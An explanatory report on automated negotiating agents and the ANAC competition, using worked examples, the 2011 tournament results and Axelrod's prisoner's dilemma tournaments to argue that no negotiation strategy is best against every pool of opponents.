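# Why no negotiation strategy is best in every setting, and how tournament results depend on the opponents

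## What do negotiating agents do, and how does a tournament score them?

Automated negotiation is the branch of computer science that builds programs, called negotiating agents, to bargain on someone's behalf. An agent's strategy is the set of rules it uses to choose its moves. Agents for a buyer and a seller might settle the brand and screen size of a laptop, while agents for a power company and a large customer might settle the hours when the customer cuts its electricity use. To compare strategies, researchers usually hold a tournament in which every agent bargains with every other. The organisers average what each agent earned, and the agent with the highest average wins.

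A tournament win may show only that a strategy did well against the agents that entered, on the bargaining problems the organisers set, and not that it is the best strategy. This report is about how much we can conclude about a strategy from a win.

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) is the field's annual tournament, and its main league is the Automated Negotiation League (ANL). *ChargingBoul* (2025) reports that the agent of that name came second in the 2022 league with an average score of 0.724 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.001 behind the winner. Another team's agent, LuckAgent2022, had a bug that stopped it from reaching agreement in most of its negotiations. After its creators fixed the bug, the organisers reran the tournament unofficially, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. Fixing an opponent may therefore have changed which agent won, although the original gap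 of 0.001 was so small that chance could also explain the change.

### Issues, outcomes and utility

A negotiation concerns one or more issues, each with a list of possible values. An outcome consists of one value for each issue. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analyses the 2011 edition of ANAC. For that edition, one team wrote a laptop sale with three issues (brand, hard disk, monitor) and three options for each, which makes 27 possible outcomes. Another wrote an electricity negotiation with eight time slots and five levels of reduction in each, which makes 390,625.

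Each party has a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number from 0 to 1 for how much that party values it. The commonest form is linear additive, a weighted sum over the issues:

$$U(\omega) = w_1 v_1(\omega_1) + w_2 v_2(\omega_2) + \dots + w_n v_n(\omega_n)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the value that outcome $\omega$ gives to issue $i$, and the function $v_i$ scores that value from 0 to 1. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and represent how much each issue matters. A scenario is one bargaining problem, consisting of the possible outcomes and both parties' utilities for them.

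Take an invented laptop sale with two issues, price (low, middle or high) and warranty (one year or three). The buyer puts a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on warranty, scores the low, middle and high price at 1, 0.5 and 0, and scores the long warranty at 1 and the short one at 0. The seller puts 0.8 on price and 0.2 on warranty and scores every value the other way round. A middle price with a three-year warranty is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7 to the buyer and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 to the seller. The full scenario has six outcomes:

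| Price | Warranty | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 years | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Low | 1 year | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 3 years | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Middle | 1 year | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| High | 3 years | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| High | 1 year | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The two sides disagree about both issues, but some deals are better than others for both because they weigh the issues differently. Suppose they are about to agree on the middle price with a one-year warranty. Switching to the high price with a three-year warranty raises the buyer's utility from 0.3 to 0.4 and the seller's from 0.6 to 0.8.

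An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Four of the six outcomes are efficient, all except the low price and the middle price with a one-year warranty. The efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier, and most of the skill in negotiating over many issues lies in getting near it.

Every point on the frontier is efficient, even one that gives the buyer everything, so the parties need another criterion to choose among them. The usual reference point is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It is the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains. In the table, that is the high price with the long warranty, where the product is 0.32. Nash derived the product from a short list of conditions, including that the deal must be efficient and must not depend on the scale used to express either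 party's utility. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) reports each agent's own utility and how far its agreements were from the Pareto frontier and the Nash solution.

A party's gain is the utility it gets from a deal minus its reservation value, which is the utility it receives if the talks fail. No sensible agent accepts a deal worth less than its reservation value. Suppose another shop offers the buyer a deal worth 0.3. The high price with the long warranty now gains the buyer only 0.1, and the product falls to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The middle price with the long warranty gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so it becomes the Nash solution. In ANAC 2011, both sides received zero if they failed to agree. Later editions gave each agent a private reservation value. The reason, according to Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017) in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, is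 that even an opponent that has correctly estimated an agent's preferences then remains unsure when that agent might walk away.

The agents can't work all of this out by arithmetic, because neither can see the whole table. Both know the list of possible outcomes, but each knows only its own utilities. In 2011 an agent knew only that its opponent's utility function was additive, and did not know even which value of an issue the opponent liked best.

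### Offers and deadlines

The agents negotiate using the alternating offers protocol. One agent makes an opening offer, which is always a complete outcome. The other can then accept it, make a counteroffer or walk away, according to the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026). A counteroffer cancels the previous offer and passes the turn back. The negotiation ends when an agent accepts, an agent walks away or the deadline arrives.

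Negotiations have a deadline partly because, as Jonker and colleagues point out, they might otherwise never end, and an agent with unlimited time could learn the opponent's preferences by trying a great many proposals. In ANAC 2011, the two agents shared three minutes of real time. The number of rounds was unpredictable because a slow opponent used up time for both. The 2026 league instead limits the number of rounds and gives the agents that limit in advance.

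Some scenarios also make delay costly before the deadline. A discount factor $d$ between 0 and 1 shrinks the value of a deal as time passes. If $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, an agreement with utility $U$ at time $t$ pays

$$U \cdot d^{\,t}$$

The 2011 laptop scenario had a discount factor of 0.424, so a deal worth 0.8 at the start was worth about 0.52 at half-time and 0.34 at the end. Four of the eight scenarios in that year's final had a factor of 1, so waiting hurt an agent only if the talks ended without a deal.

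### What a strategy has to decide

A negotiating agent repeatedly decides what to offer, what to accept, and what to infer about the other side. *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies* assigns these decisions to separate components (a bidding strategy, an acceptance condition, and an opponent model) and shows that most existing agents fit this scheme.

BRAMAgent, a 2011 finalist from Ben-Gurion University, is a simple example. It models its opponent by counting how often each value of each issue appears in the opponent's ten most recent offers. While collecting the first ten, it keeps proposing its own favourite outcome. After that, it tries to include as many of the opponent's favoured values as possible in its offers without letting its own utility fall below a threshold. During the first minute, the threshold is 93% of the best utility it could get.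 It then drops to 85% until two and a half minutes, 70% until five seconds before the end, and 20% after that. BRAMAgent accepts any offer above the same threshold. ChargingBoul instead works out its next offer first, and accepts the opponent's offer if that is better for it than the one it was about to make.

Inferring an opponent's preferences is the unreliable part, because the evidence comes from the opponent, who has reasons to mislead. The rules of the 2026 league give an example in which Anna and Bart are dividing a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart likes bananas best. If Anna pretends that bananas are her favourite too, she can present it as a sacrifice to let Bart have the bananas while she takes the apples and cherries. Bart gladly accepts, and Anna gets her two favourite fruits.

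Each of these choices has a drawback that depends on the opponent. BRAMAgent's last-minute drop to 20% saves the deal when the opponent will not move, but it gives away utility when the opponent was about to concede. Designers have developed many families of strategy in response.

### The competition and its founders' aims

ANAC began in 2010 as a joint project of Catholijn Jonker, Koen Hindriks and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Sarit Kraus and Raz Lin at Bar-Ilan University, according to the University of Southampton's slides *The Third Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (2012). Jonker and colleagues write that before the competition, researchers presented individual solutions and claimed improvements based on rather specific example domains. Many tested their agents only against simple opponents, each in a home-made environment, so nobody could compare the results.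 *GENIUS*, by Lin, Kraus and colleagues (2012), describes the software that the founders built to solve these problems, a common platform with a shared stock of scenarios and agents. They argued that it was needed because an agent tailored to one domain is useless in a new one.

The founders' stated goals include encouraging agents that negotiate well in a variety of circumstances and evaluating different strategies objectively. The 2011 rules follow from these goals. The entrants wrote the scenarios, which reduced the organisers' influence on the result. Each agent began every negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, so it had to treat every opponent as new.

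The competition grew from seven teams in 2010 to 24 in 2015, and its task has changed almost every year. ANAC (2026) announces the eighteenth edition for August 2027 in Kyoto. In one run on the leaderboard of ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), about 40 agents took part in 25,600 negotiations across eight scenarios.

### The round-robin score

ANAC is a round-robin tournament, so every agent meets every other. In 2011, eighteen agents played a qualifying round on eighteen scenarios, and the best eight went on to a final on eight scenarios. Each pair met twice in each scenario, swapping roles, so an agent played both the buyer and the seller of the laptop. With 28 pairs of finalists, one run of the final took 28 × 2 × 8 = 448 negotiations. Baarslag and colleagues ran the final thirty times for their analysis.

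Write $P$ for the set of agents and $U_\Omega(p, p')$ for the average utility that agent $p$ obtained against agent $p'$ in scenario $\Omega$. The score of $p$ in that scenario is

$$U_\Omega(p) = \frac{\sum_{p' \in P,\; p' \neq p} U_\Omega(p, p')}{|P| - 1}$$

and its final score is the average of this over all scenarios. Only the agent's own utility enters the formula. A deal at 0.7 for one side counts the same for that side whether the other got 0.7 or 0.1, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. Other scoring rules exist, and they can produce other winners.

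HardHeaded, from Delft, won in 2011. Its average scores over the eight scenarios were 0.732, 0.674, 0.706, 0.913, 0.764, 0.783 and 0.669 against its seven opponents, and the mean of these is its final score of 0.749. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan, came second with 0.740.

The condition $p' \neq p$ excludes self-play, meaning negotiation between two copies of the same agent. The tournament did not need to run such matches, but Baarslag and colleagues ran them afterwards for their own analysis. HardHeaded did badly against itself, scoring 0.576, while Gahboninho scored 0.713. If those matches had counted, HardHeaded's average would have dropped to 0.727 and Gahboninho would have won with 0.736. Excluding self-play affects the ranking because each entrant then faces a different set of opponents. The other finalists earned least against HardHeaded, 0.609 on average, and HardHeaded was the only finalist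 that did not have to face it.

### Three meanings of "best"

"The best strategy" can mean several things, each with its own term in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent, or on average against a given pool of opponents. The payoff table of the 2011 final lists what each of the eight agents earned against each opponent, so it shows which of the eight did best against each one. Against IAMhaggler2011, a finalist from Southampton, HardHeaded earned the most, with 0.913. Against HardHeaded, TheNegotiator, which came fifth in the tournament, earned the most, with 0.651.

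An equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing its own alone. Two copies of HardHeaded are not in equilibrium, since either side could switch to TheNegotiator and raise its earnings from 0.576 to 0.651. For a simpler kind of bargaining, the equilibrium can be worked out in advance. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts that the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that alternating offers with discounting have exactly one equilibrium in which every threat is credible at every stage, and that it leads to essentially the deal Nash had derived from his conditions. ANAC's agents, unlike Rubinstein's bargainers, do not know each other's preferences, and Jonker and colleagues give this as the reason why their designers rely on rules of thumb and have to test them by simulation.

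A dominant strategy does at least as well as every alternative against every possible opponent. This is the strongest of the three claims, and it is what people tend to mean when they call a tournament winner the best. Anyone with a dominant strategy could enter it without knowing the other entrants. None of the eight finalists of 2011 was dominant even within that small field, since HardHeaded was the best choice against IAMhaggler2011 and a poor one against itself. After six editions, the organisers listed as a lesson learned that no single strategy outperforms all others over all possible scenarios (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*). They named the opponent's strategy, the size of the domain and the competitiveness of the scenario among the factors that determine an agent's performance.

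## Why can no strategy be best against every opponent?

One scenario from the 2011 final is small enough to analyse by hand. Bar-Ilan's team wrote it and named it Nice or Die, and it has only three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Utility to A | Utility to B |
|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 0.16 | 1 |
| Even split | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A's favourite | 1 | 0.16 |

Failing to agree pays zero, and the scenario has no discounting.

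If agent A meets a hardliner, which repeats its own favourite offer throughout, A can accept a utility of 0.16 or get nothing, so its best reply is to accept. A linear conceder instead lowers its demand at a constant rate from the best utility available to the worst. In a three-minute negotiation, it proposes its own favourite for 75 seconds, then the even split, and then A's favourite for the last 15 seconds. A's best reply is to refuse every offer until the last 15 seconds, then accept its favourite for a utility of 1.

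An agent that accepts the first offer gets 0.16 against each opponent. An agent that never yields gets 1 against the conceder and 0 against the hardliner.

### Opponents that look the same until the last move

A does not have to choose in advance. It could keep demanding 1 and accept 0.16 on its final turn if the opponent has not conceded. This adaptive agent gets 1 from the linear conceder and 0.16 from the hardliner, the most any agent can get from each.

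It succeeds because the linear conceder reveals its strategy early. A firm opponent and a bluffing one could instead both repeat their own favourite outcome on every turn but the last. On the last move, the bluffer accepts whatever A is demanding, while the firm opponent lets the deadline pass. Just before that move, A has to decide whether to take 0.16 or demand 1 again. It has seen the same offers from both opponents, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

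If a share $p$ of the opponents are bluffers, A's two options earn on average

$$\text{hold out: } p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p \qquad\qquad \text{yield: } 0.16$$

Holding out is better than yielding if $p$ is above 0.16, and worse if $p$ is below it. Proposing the even split on the final turn does not help, since the firm opponent refuses it and the bluffer would have conceded more. Choosing at random does not help either. If A yields with probability $q$, it earns $0.16q$ from the firm opponent and $0.16q + (1-q)$ from the bluffer, so the best $q$ is 1 against the firm opponent but 0 against the bluffer.

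A better opponent model would not solve this, because the two opponents differ only in a move they make after A decides. A could learn $p$ from long experience, but $p$ describes the pool, not the particular opponent A faces.

Real agents may seldom be this hard to read, but a single pair like this is enough to rule out a strategy that is best against everyone. Designers also have a reason to build bluffers, since an agent that reveals early that it will give way gives its opponents a reason to wait.

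The 2011 scores suggest that holding out worked well against that year's pool. In Baarslag and colleagues' results for Nice or Die, HardHeaded and BRAMAgent share first place with 0.571. An agent would average that if it scored 1 against four of its seven opponents and 0 against the other three. BRAMAgent never accepts 0.16, because its lowest threshold is 0.2. ValueModelAgent, which may end a negotiation by sending back the best offer it has received, came last with 0.137. An agent would average that if it settled for 0.16 with six opponents and reached no agreement with the seventh. Against seven hardliners, however, an agent that yields would have scored higher than one that holds out.

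### Teachers and learners

The adaptive agent has another weakness, which appears when its opponents include copies of itself. Both copies demand 1 until one of them reaches its final turn and gives way. That copy gets 0.16 and the other gets 1, so over many meetings each averages 0.58. The payoff table for the three strategies in Nice or Die is then:

| Strategy | Against a hardliner | Against a linear conceder | Against an adaptive agent |
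|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear conceder | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Adaptive agent | 0.16 | 1 | 0.58 |

No strategy has the highest number in every column. The adaptive agent does at least as well as the others against a hardliner and against a linear conceder, but a hardliner does better against an adaptive agent than another adaptive agent does. Let $h$ and $a$ be the shares of hardliners and adaptive agents in the pool. The adaptive agent's average exceeds the hardliner's by $0.16h - 0.42a$, so it does better only if hardliners outnumber adaptive agents by more than about 2.6 to 1. The number of linear conceders doesn't affect this comparison, since both strategies get 1 from them.

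Baarslag and colleagues describe this conflict as the teacher and learner dilemma. A teacher holds its position so that the opponent will adapt to it, and a learner adapts to the opponent. Teaching works only if the other side learns. They partly attribute HardHeaded's victory in 2011 to this, since most of the other finalists adapted to some degree. In the electricity scenario, where the parties' interests conflict strongly, HardHeaded never reached agreement with a copy of itself and scored zero, but it did well against opponents that gave way. Baarslag and colleagues compare this to the Hawk–Dove game, a model of animals contesting a resource, in which aggression benefits an animal if its rival retreats but not if its rival is also aggressive.

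*Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes an earlier competition, the Lemonade Stand Game, that posed the same dilemma. Every day for 100 days, three players each choose one of twelve places on an island for a lemonade stand, and each wants to be as far as possible from the other two. Two players who stand directly opposite each other can do well at the expense of the third. To form such a pair, one has to stay put while the other moves. If each waits for the other to move, or both keep moving, they may never pair up.

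Learning programs can fall into the roles of standing firm and giving way without anyone assigning them. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) studied the game of chicken, in which each side wants to stand firm but the worst result for both comes when neither gives way. When two programs learned without considering each other's learning, one ended up always standing firm and the other always giving way. When they took each other's learning into account, one could steer its opponent into giving way almost every time.

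Players may give up some immediate payoff to teach an opponent to act differently later, as *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) points out, but they gain nothing in return if the opponent does not respond. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) discusses strategies for repeated games that are meant to make cooperation worthwhile for the opponent while securing the larger share of the gains for the player who uses them. Some learners never respond to such a strategy because each step towards cooperation brings them too small an advantage to notice. If two players each understand what the other is doing, both may refuse the unfair share and end up with very low scores.

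### What the argument rules out

None of this means that all strategies are equally good. If $\mu_j$ is the share of opponent $j$ in a pool, the average utility of strategy $s$ is

$$U(s, \mu) = \sum_j \mu_j \, U(s, j)$$

Anyone who knows the pool and has a finite list of strategies can calculate this average for each and pick the strategy with the highest, so every known pool has a best strategy from that list. But the argument rules out a single strategy that is best for all pools. Such a strategy would have to be dominant, because a pool can consist of just one kind of opponent.

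One strategy may still be dominant among a particular set of entrants. If nobody enters a hardliner in the table above, the adaptive agent does better than the linear conceder against both remaining opponents. It earns 1 instead of 0.3 against the conceder, and 0.58 instead of 0.16 against a copy of itself. One team could end that dominance by entering a hardliner, so the organisers can infer little from it about how the winner would do against agents that nobody entered.

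### Axelrod's proof

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved a similar result for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defection is dominant, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

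Repetition removes the dominant choice. Let $w$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of each round relative to the one before it. It is below 1 because players may value later points less, or may never meet again. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, considers two opponents. One always defects, and the best reply to it is always to defect. The other cooperates until the player defects once and then defects forever, a rule that he calls permanent retaliation. Write $T$ for the 5 points from defecting alone, $R$ for the 3 points from mutual cooperation and $P$ for the 1 point from mutual defection. Cooperating forever with the retaliator earns $R + wR + w^2R + \dots = R/(1-w)$. Defecting from the start earns $T$ once and $P$ in every later round. Cooperation is therefore better if

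$$\frac{R}{1-w} > T + \frac{wP}{1-w}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad w > \frac{T-R}{T-P} = \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

If the future has more than this weight, the best first move is to defect against one opponent and cooperate with the other. No rule can do both, not even an adaptive one, because the first move comes before there is any information about the opponent.

One of the two possible mistakes can lose more points than the other. With $w = 0.9$, a player who opens by cooperating with the constant defector scores at most 9 points instead of 10, while one who opens by defecting against the retaliator scores at most 14 instead of 30. In a pool of only these two opponents, opening with cooperation is better on average when more than one in seventeen is a retaliator. The right choice depends on a proportion in the pool, as with the 0.16 in Nice or Die.

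### Axelrod's tournaments and what later researchers found in them

Axelrod is better known for two computer tournaments that seemed to have a universal winner. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won the first tournament against thirteen other entries and a program that chose at random. It also won the second, which had 62 entries, although all the entrants knew it had won the first.

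Axelrod called Tit for Tat very robust because it also won five of six hypothetical versions of the second tournament, in which he gave extra influence to different kinds of entry. But he repeated that there is "no absolutely best rule independent of the environment", and his own results for Tit for Two Tats are an example. This strategy, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament with 532 points a game to Tit for Tat's 504. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, where it came 24th. One of its new opponents, TESTER, defects on every other move unless the other player retaliates. Tit for Two Tats never punished TESTER because it never defects twice in a row.

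A single weak entry could also decide who came first. Axelrod called two of the low-ranking programs in the first tournament kingmakers, because the leaders' order depended largely on how they did against these two. The more important was DOWNING, which estimated whether its opponent responded to its moves and defected if the opponent seemed unresponsive. Tit for Tat earned 597 points against DOWNING, while the third-placed program earned only 158. Without DOWNING's results, the third-placed program wins with an average of 509 and Tit for Tat falls to 498.

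Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the same table to test how much the format mattered. (Amnon Rapoport is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for Tat reached the final in 42.1% of cases, more often than any other program, but won only 11.0% of the tournaments. The program that had come second in the original tournament won 30.0%. Tit for Tat did well in the groups, where it met weak programs, and lost its advantage in finals against other cooperative ones. However, the top eight programs earned about 600 points a game from one another, so a point or two often decided the winner.

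Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by how many opponents they outscored. Tit for Tat came last because it can never score more than the player it is copying. This is a weaker objection to Axelrod, because he had asked entrants to maximise their points rather than beat their opponents.

The programs from the second tournament survive. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31%. Even with the same entrants, Axelrod's single run had roughly a one in three chance of producing another winner.

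They then added one to four new strategies to the original field, and Tit for Tat still won a large proportion of the tournaments. It did not win a much larger tournament that included every strategy in a library of more than 250, where the best of the 1980s entries came 16th. In a 2025 post about the paper, Knight concludes that the original field suited Tit for Tat particularly well, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake".

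Researchers had used machine learning to train almost all of the top fifteen strategies in the large tournament. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) presents strategies of this kind, most of which remember many rounds of play. "Dominant" in the title can only mean that they do extremely well in tournaments, since Axelrod's proof rules out a dominant strategy in the game-theoretic sense.

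### How far the comparison with bargaining goes

In both settings, the two sides' interests only partly conflict, and the best move depends on how the other side will respond. Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where a player can safely assume the opponent will make the most damaging reply. A player who assumes this in the prisoner's dilemma will never cooperate. A negotiator who assumes it in Nice or Die will treat every opponent as a hardliner and always settle for 0.16, even against opponents that were about to concede 1.

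The advice people drew from Tit for Tat applies less well to bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a player who always defects is to defect too. But if a bargaining opponent never concedes, copying it leads to no agreement, so the best reply is to concede, provided that its offer is better than no deal.

Copying is also harder in bargaining. A player in the prisoner's dilemma can see whether the opponent cooperated, but a negotiator that does not know the opponent's preferences cannot be sure whether a new offer is a concession. The Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent, a 2011 finalist from Delft, had to model those preferences to match its opponent's concessions. It came seventh of the eight finalists with a score of 0.678, although this was statistically indistinguishable from the scores of the three agents just above it.

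Negotiation also differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in its timing. Players of the prisoner's dilemma score in every round, so they can punish a defection and still gain from cooperation later. Negotiators score once, when the negotiation ends, and the agents of 2011 could not punish a greedy opponent at the next meeting because they had no memory of the last one. In his second tournament, Axelrod also kept the number of rounds secret so that nobody could exploit the last move. Negotiating agents usually know their deadline, and the bluffer and the firm opponent in Nice or Die differed on the last move before it.

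## How have negotiation strategies been classified?

No negotiation strategy does best against every opponent, but if opponents came in a few recognisable kinds, a designer could prepare a good reply to each. Researchers have classified strategies by the rule that sets an agent's demands, by how far the agent concedes in tests, and by its individual moves. These classifications are useful for comparing agents only if an agent's class predicts what it will earn.

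### What makes an agent lower its demand

*Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) describes three families of tactics for agents that negotiate over the provision of services. A time-dependent agent lowers its demand as the deadline approaches. A resource-dependent agent lowers its demand as it runs short of another resource, such as money or other sellers it could turn to. A behaviour-dependent agent bases its concessions on those of its opponent, as Tit for Tat does.

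The time-dependent family has a simple formula. Let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest utility the agent will demand. At time $t$, which again runs from 0 to 1, the agent proposes the outcome whose utility is closest to

$$P_{\min} + (P_{\max} - P_{\min})\,(1 - t^{1/e})$$

The parameter $e$ sets the shape of the curve. A value below 1 gives a Boulware tactic, which concedes little until near the deadline. It is named after Lemuel Boulware, a General Electric executive known for making one offer and refusing to improve it. A value above 1 gives a Conceder tactic, which makes most of its concessions early. If the agent's demands fall from 1 to 0, its demand halfway to the deadline is $1 - 0.5^5 = 0.97$ for $e = 0.2$, $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ for $e = 1$, and $1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.29$ for $e = 2$.

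| Tactic | Demand at a quarter of the time | At half time | At 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware ($e = 0.2$) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Linear ($e = 1$) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conceder ($e = 2$) | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Nothing in the formula helps a designer choose $e$. Baarslag (2016), in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*, remarks that even the winners of ANAC 2010 and 2011 used rather arbitrary curves. He uses a house sale to show what a reasoned choice would require. A seller can make only one offer, will accept no less than $250,000, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000. The best price is $275,000, which maximises the seller's gain multiplied by the chance of acceptance. If the buyer's limit could be no higher than $280,000, the best price would be $265,000. The right concession therefore depends on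 which buyers the seller expects to meet.

Many real agents also combine features of more than one family. Agent K, which won in 2010, sets its demand at time $t$ to $1 - (1 - E(t))\,t^{\alpha}$, where $E(t)$ is its estimate of the best offer the opponent will ever make and $\alpha$ controls the speed. This is the time-dependent curve, except that its lower end depends on the opponent's behaviour, so Agent K belongs to two families. HardHeaded lowers its demand by a fixed function of time, but uses a model of the opponent to choose among offers that are about equally good for itself.

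### Taking an agent apart

Such mixtures are easier to describe if we divide an agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition, as in the first section. HardHeaded's fixed curve, for example, is part of its bidding strategy, whatever its opponent model does. An agent built on this framework won ANAC in 2013.

The division also lets a researcher replace one part and keep the others. Baarslag gave agents different opponent models and scored the results on a scale from 0, for the worst possible model, to 1, for perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. Some of the simplest models, which assume little more than that an opponent proposes its favoured values more often, came close to 1. A model with 70% accuracy already provided 90% of the possible performance, so a more accurate model could add little.

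However, no model was the most accurate against every opponent. The most accurate on average counted only the first 100 different offers it received. This helped against opponents that conceded, because their later offers contain values they like less, and models that counted every offer overestimated how much the opponents liked those values. The same limit made the model inaccurate against opponents that did not concede, so how well even a single part of an agent works can depend on the opponent.

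### How far an agent concedes

Baarslag and colleagues compared bidding strategies by their behaviour instead of their design. Their measure, the concession rate, uses the lowest utility $m$ that an agent demanded in any of its offers. It also uses the full yield utility, $FYU$, which is what the agent would get from its opponent's favourite outcome. An agent should never need to go below that, since any sensible opponent would accept its own favourite. The concession rate is

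$$CR = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \le FYU \\[4pt] \dfrac{1 - m}{1 - FYU} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose agent A in Nice or Die proposes its own favourite twice, then the even split, then its favourite again. Its lowest demand is 0.3 and its full yield utility is 0.16, so its concession rate is

$$\frac{1 - 0.3}{1 - 0.16} = \frac{5}{6}$$

The utility of the final deal would be a poor measure of concession, because an agent gets zero utility when talks fail, however much it conceded. The last offer would also be a poor measure, since an agent can retract a concession, as A does here. Dividing by $1 - FYU$ makes concession rates comparable across scenarios. A demand of 0.75 is a modest concession in Nice or Die, with a rate of 0.30, but the same demand has a rate of 0.50 in a scenario where conceding everything still leaves the agent with 0.5.

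For the experiment, Baarslag and colleagues needed test opponents that would bring out an agent's own behaviour. They chose a linear conceder and a hardliner because both are simple, predictable and slow to end a negotiation. Neither reacts to what the other side does, except to accept an offer identical to the one it was about to make. The eight finalists of 2011 and five benchmark strategies met both opponents in all eight scenarios, in both roles, thirty times over. One benchmark, the Random Walker, makes random offers. The average concession rates were:

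| Agent | Against the linear conceder | Against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| HardHeaded | 0.041 | 0.622 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.141 | 0.642 |
| Boulware | 0.162 | 1.000 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat Agent | 0.169 | 0.876 |
| Gahboninho | 0.219 | 0.907 |
| AgentK2 | 0.232 | 0.435 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.239 | 0.667 |
| Linear conceder | 0.414 | 1.000 |
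| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.419 | 0.987 |
| Conceder ($e = 2$) | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Random Walker | 0.848 | 0.904 |

HardHeaded conceded almost nothing to the linear conceder, which was going to concede anyway, but went a little over halfway to full concession against the hardliner, which never concedes. IAMhaggler2011 conceded almost everything to the hardliner, and conceded as much to the linear conceder as a second linear conceder did.

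### What the concession rate predicts

Baarslag and colleagues then compared the agents' concession rates with their earnings. Against the linear conceder, the less an agent conceded, the more it earned, and a straight line through the data accounted for 86% of the variation in earnings ($R^2 = 0.86$). The benchmarks probably raised this figure, since they include the most and the least conceding agents in the sample, and extreme points tend to strengthen a correlation. But the direction of the relationship is to be expected, because an agent that waits receives whatever the linear conceder gives up.

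Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to earn more, but $R^2$ was only 0.20. Moving 62% of the way to a hardliner's position gains an agent nothing, because the hardliner agrees only to its own favourite outcome. The concession rate also ignores the offers an agent accepts. An agent in Nice or Die that proposes the even split and then lets the deadline pass has a concession rate of 5/6 and earns 0. The adaptive agent from the previous section has a concession rate of 0 but earns 0.16 by accepting the hardliner's offer on its final turn.

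The concession rate therefore predicts performance when the opponent is certain to concede, and the acceptance condition matters more when the opponent is not. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that a successful competitor should be tough, especially with cooperative opponents. That advice is sound for a pool with many conceders.

### Four classes of behaviour

Baarslag used the two concession rates to define four classes, and sorted the agents of ANAC 2010 and some benchmarks into them:

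| Class | Against a linear conceder | Against a hardliner | Examples, with the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Concedes little | Concedes little | Agent K (0.12, 0.18), Nozomi (0.20, 0.22) |
| Conceder | Concedes | Concedes | Agent Smith (0.46, 1.00), linear conceder (0.43, 1.00) |
| Matcher | Concedes | Concedes little | Simple Nice Tit for Tat (0.42, 0.01) |
| Inverter | Concedes little | Concedes | Yushu (0.11, 0.95), Boulware (0.14, 1.00) |

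Agents with similar designs have similar rates. Agent Smith opens with its best offer and then concedes at a steady pace, and its rates are close to those of the linear conceder. Yushu, like Boulware, waits and then makes larger concessions near the deadline. The only matcher was a benchmark that Baarslag had added. He explains that a matcher concedes in return for its opponent's concessions, when it could have benefited from them without conceding anything.

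Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) used the classes to choose varied opponents for their tests in *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*. They studied groups that negotiate as one party, such as friends booking a hotel together. Earlier work had assumed that the other side used a time-dependent tactic.

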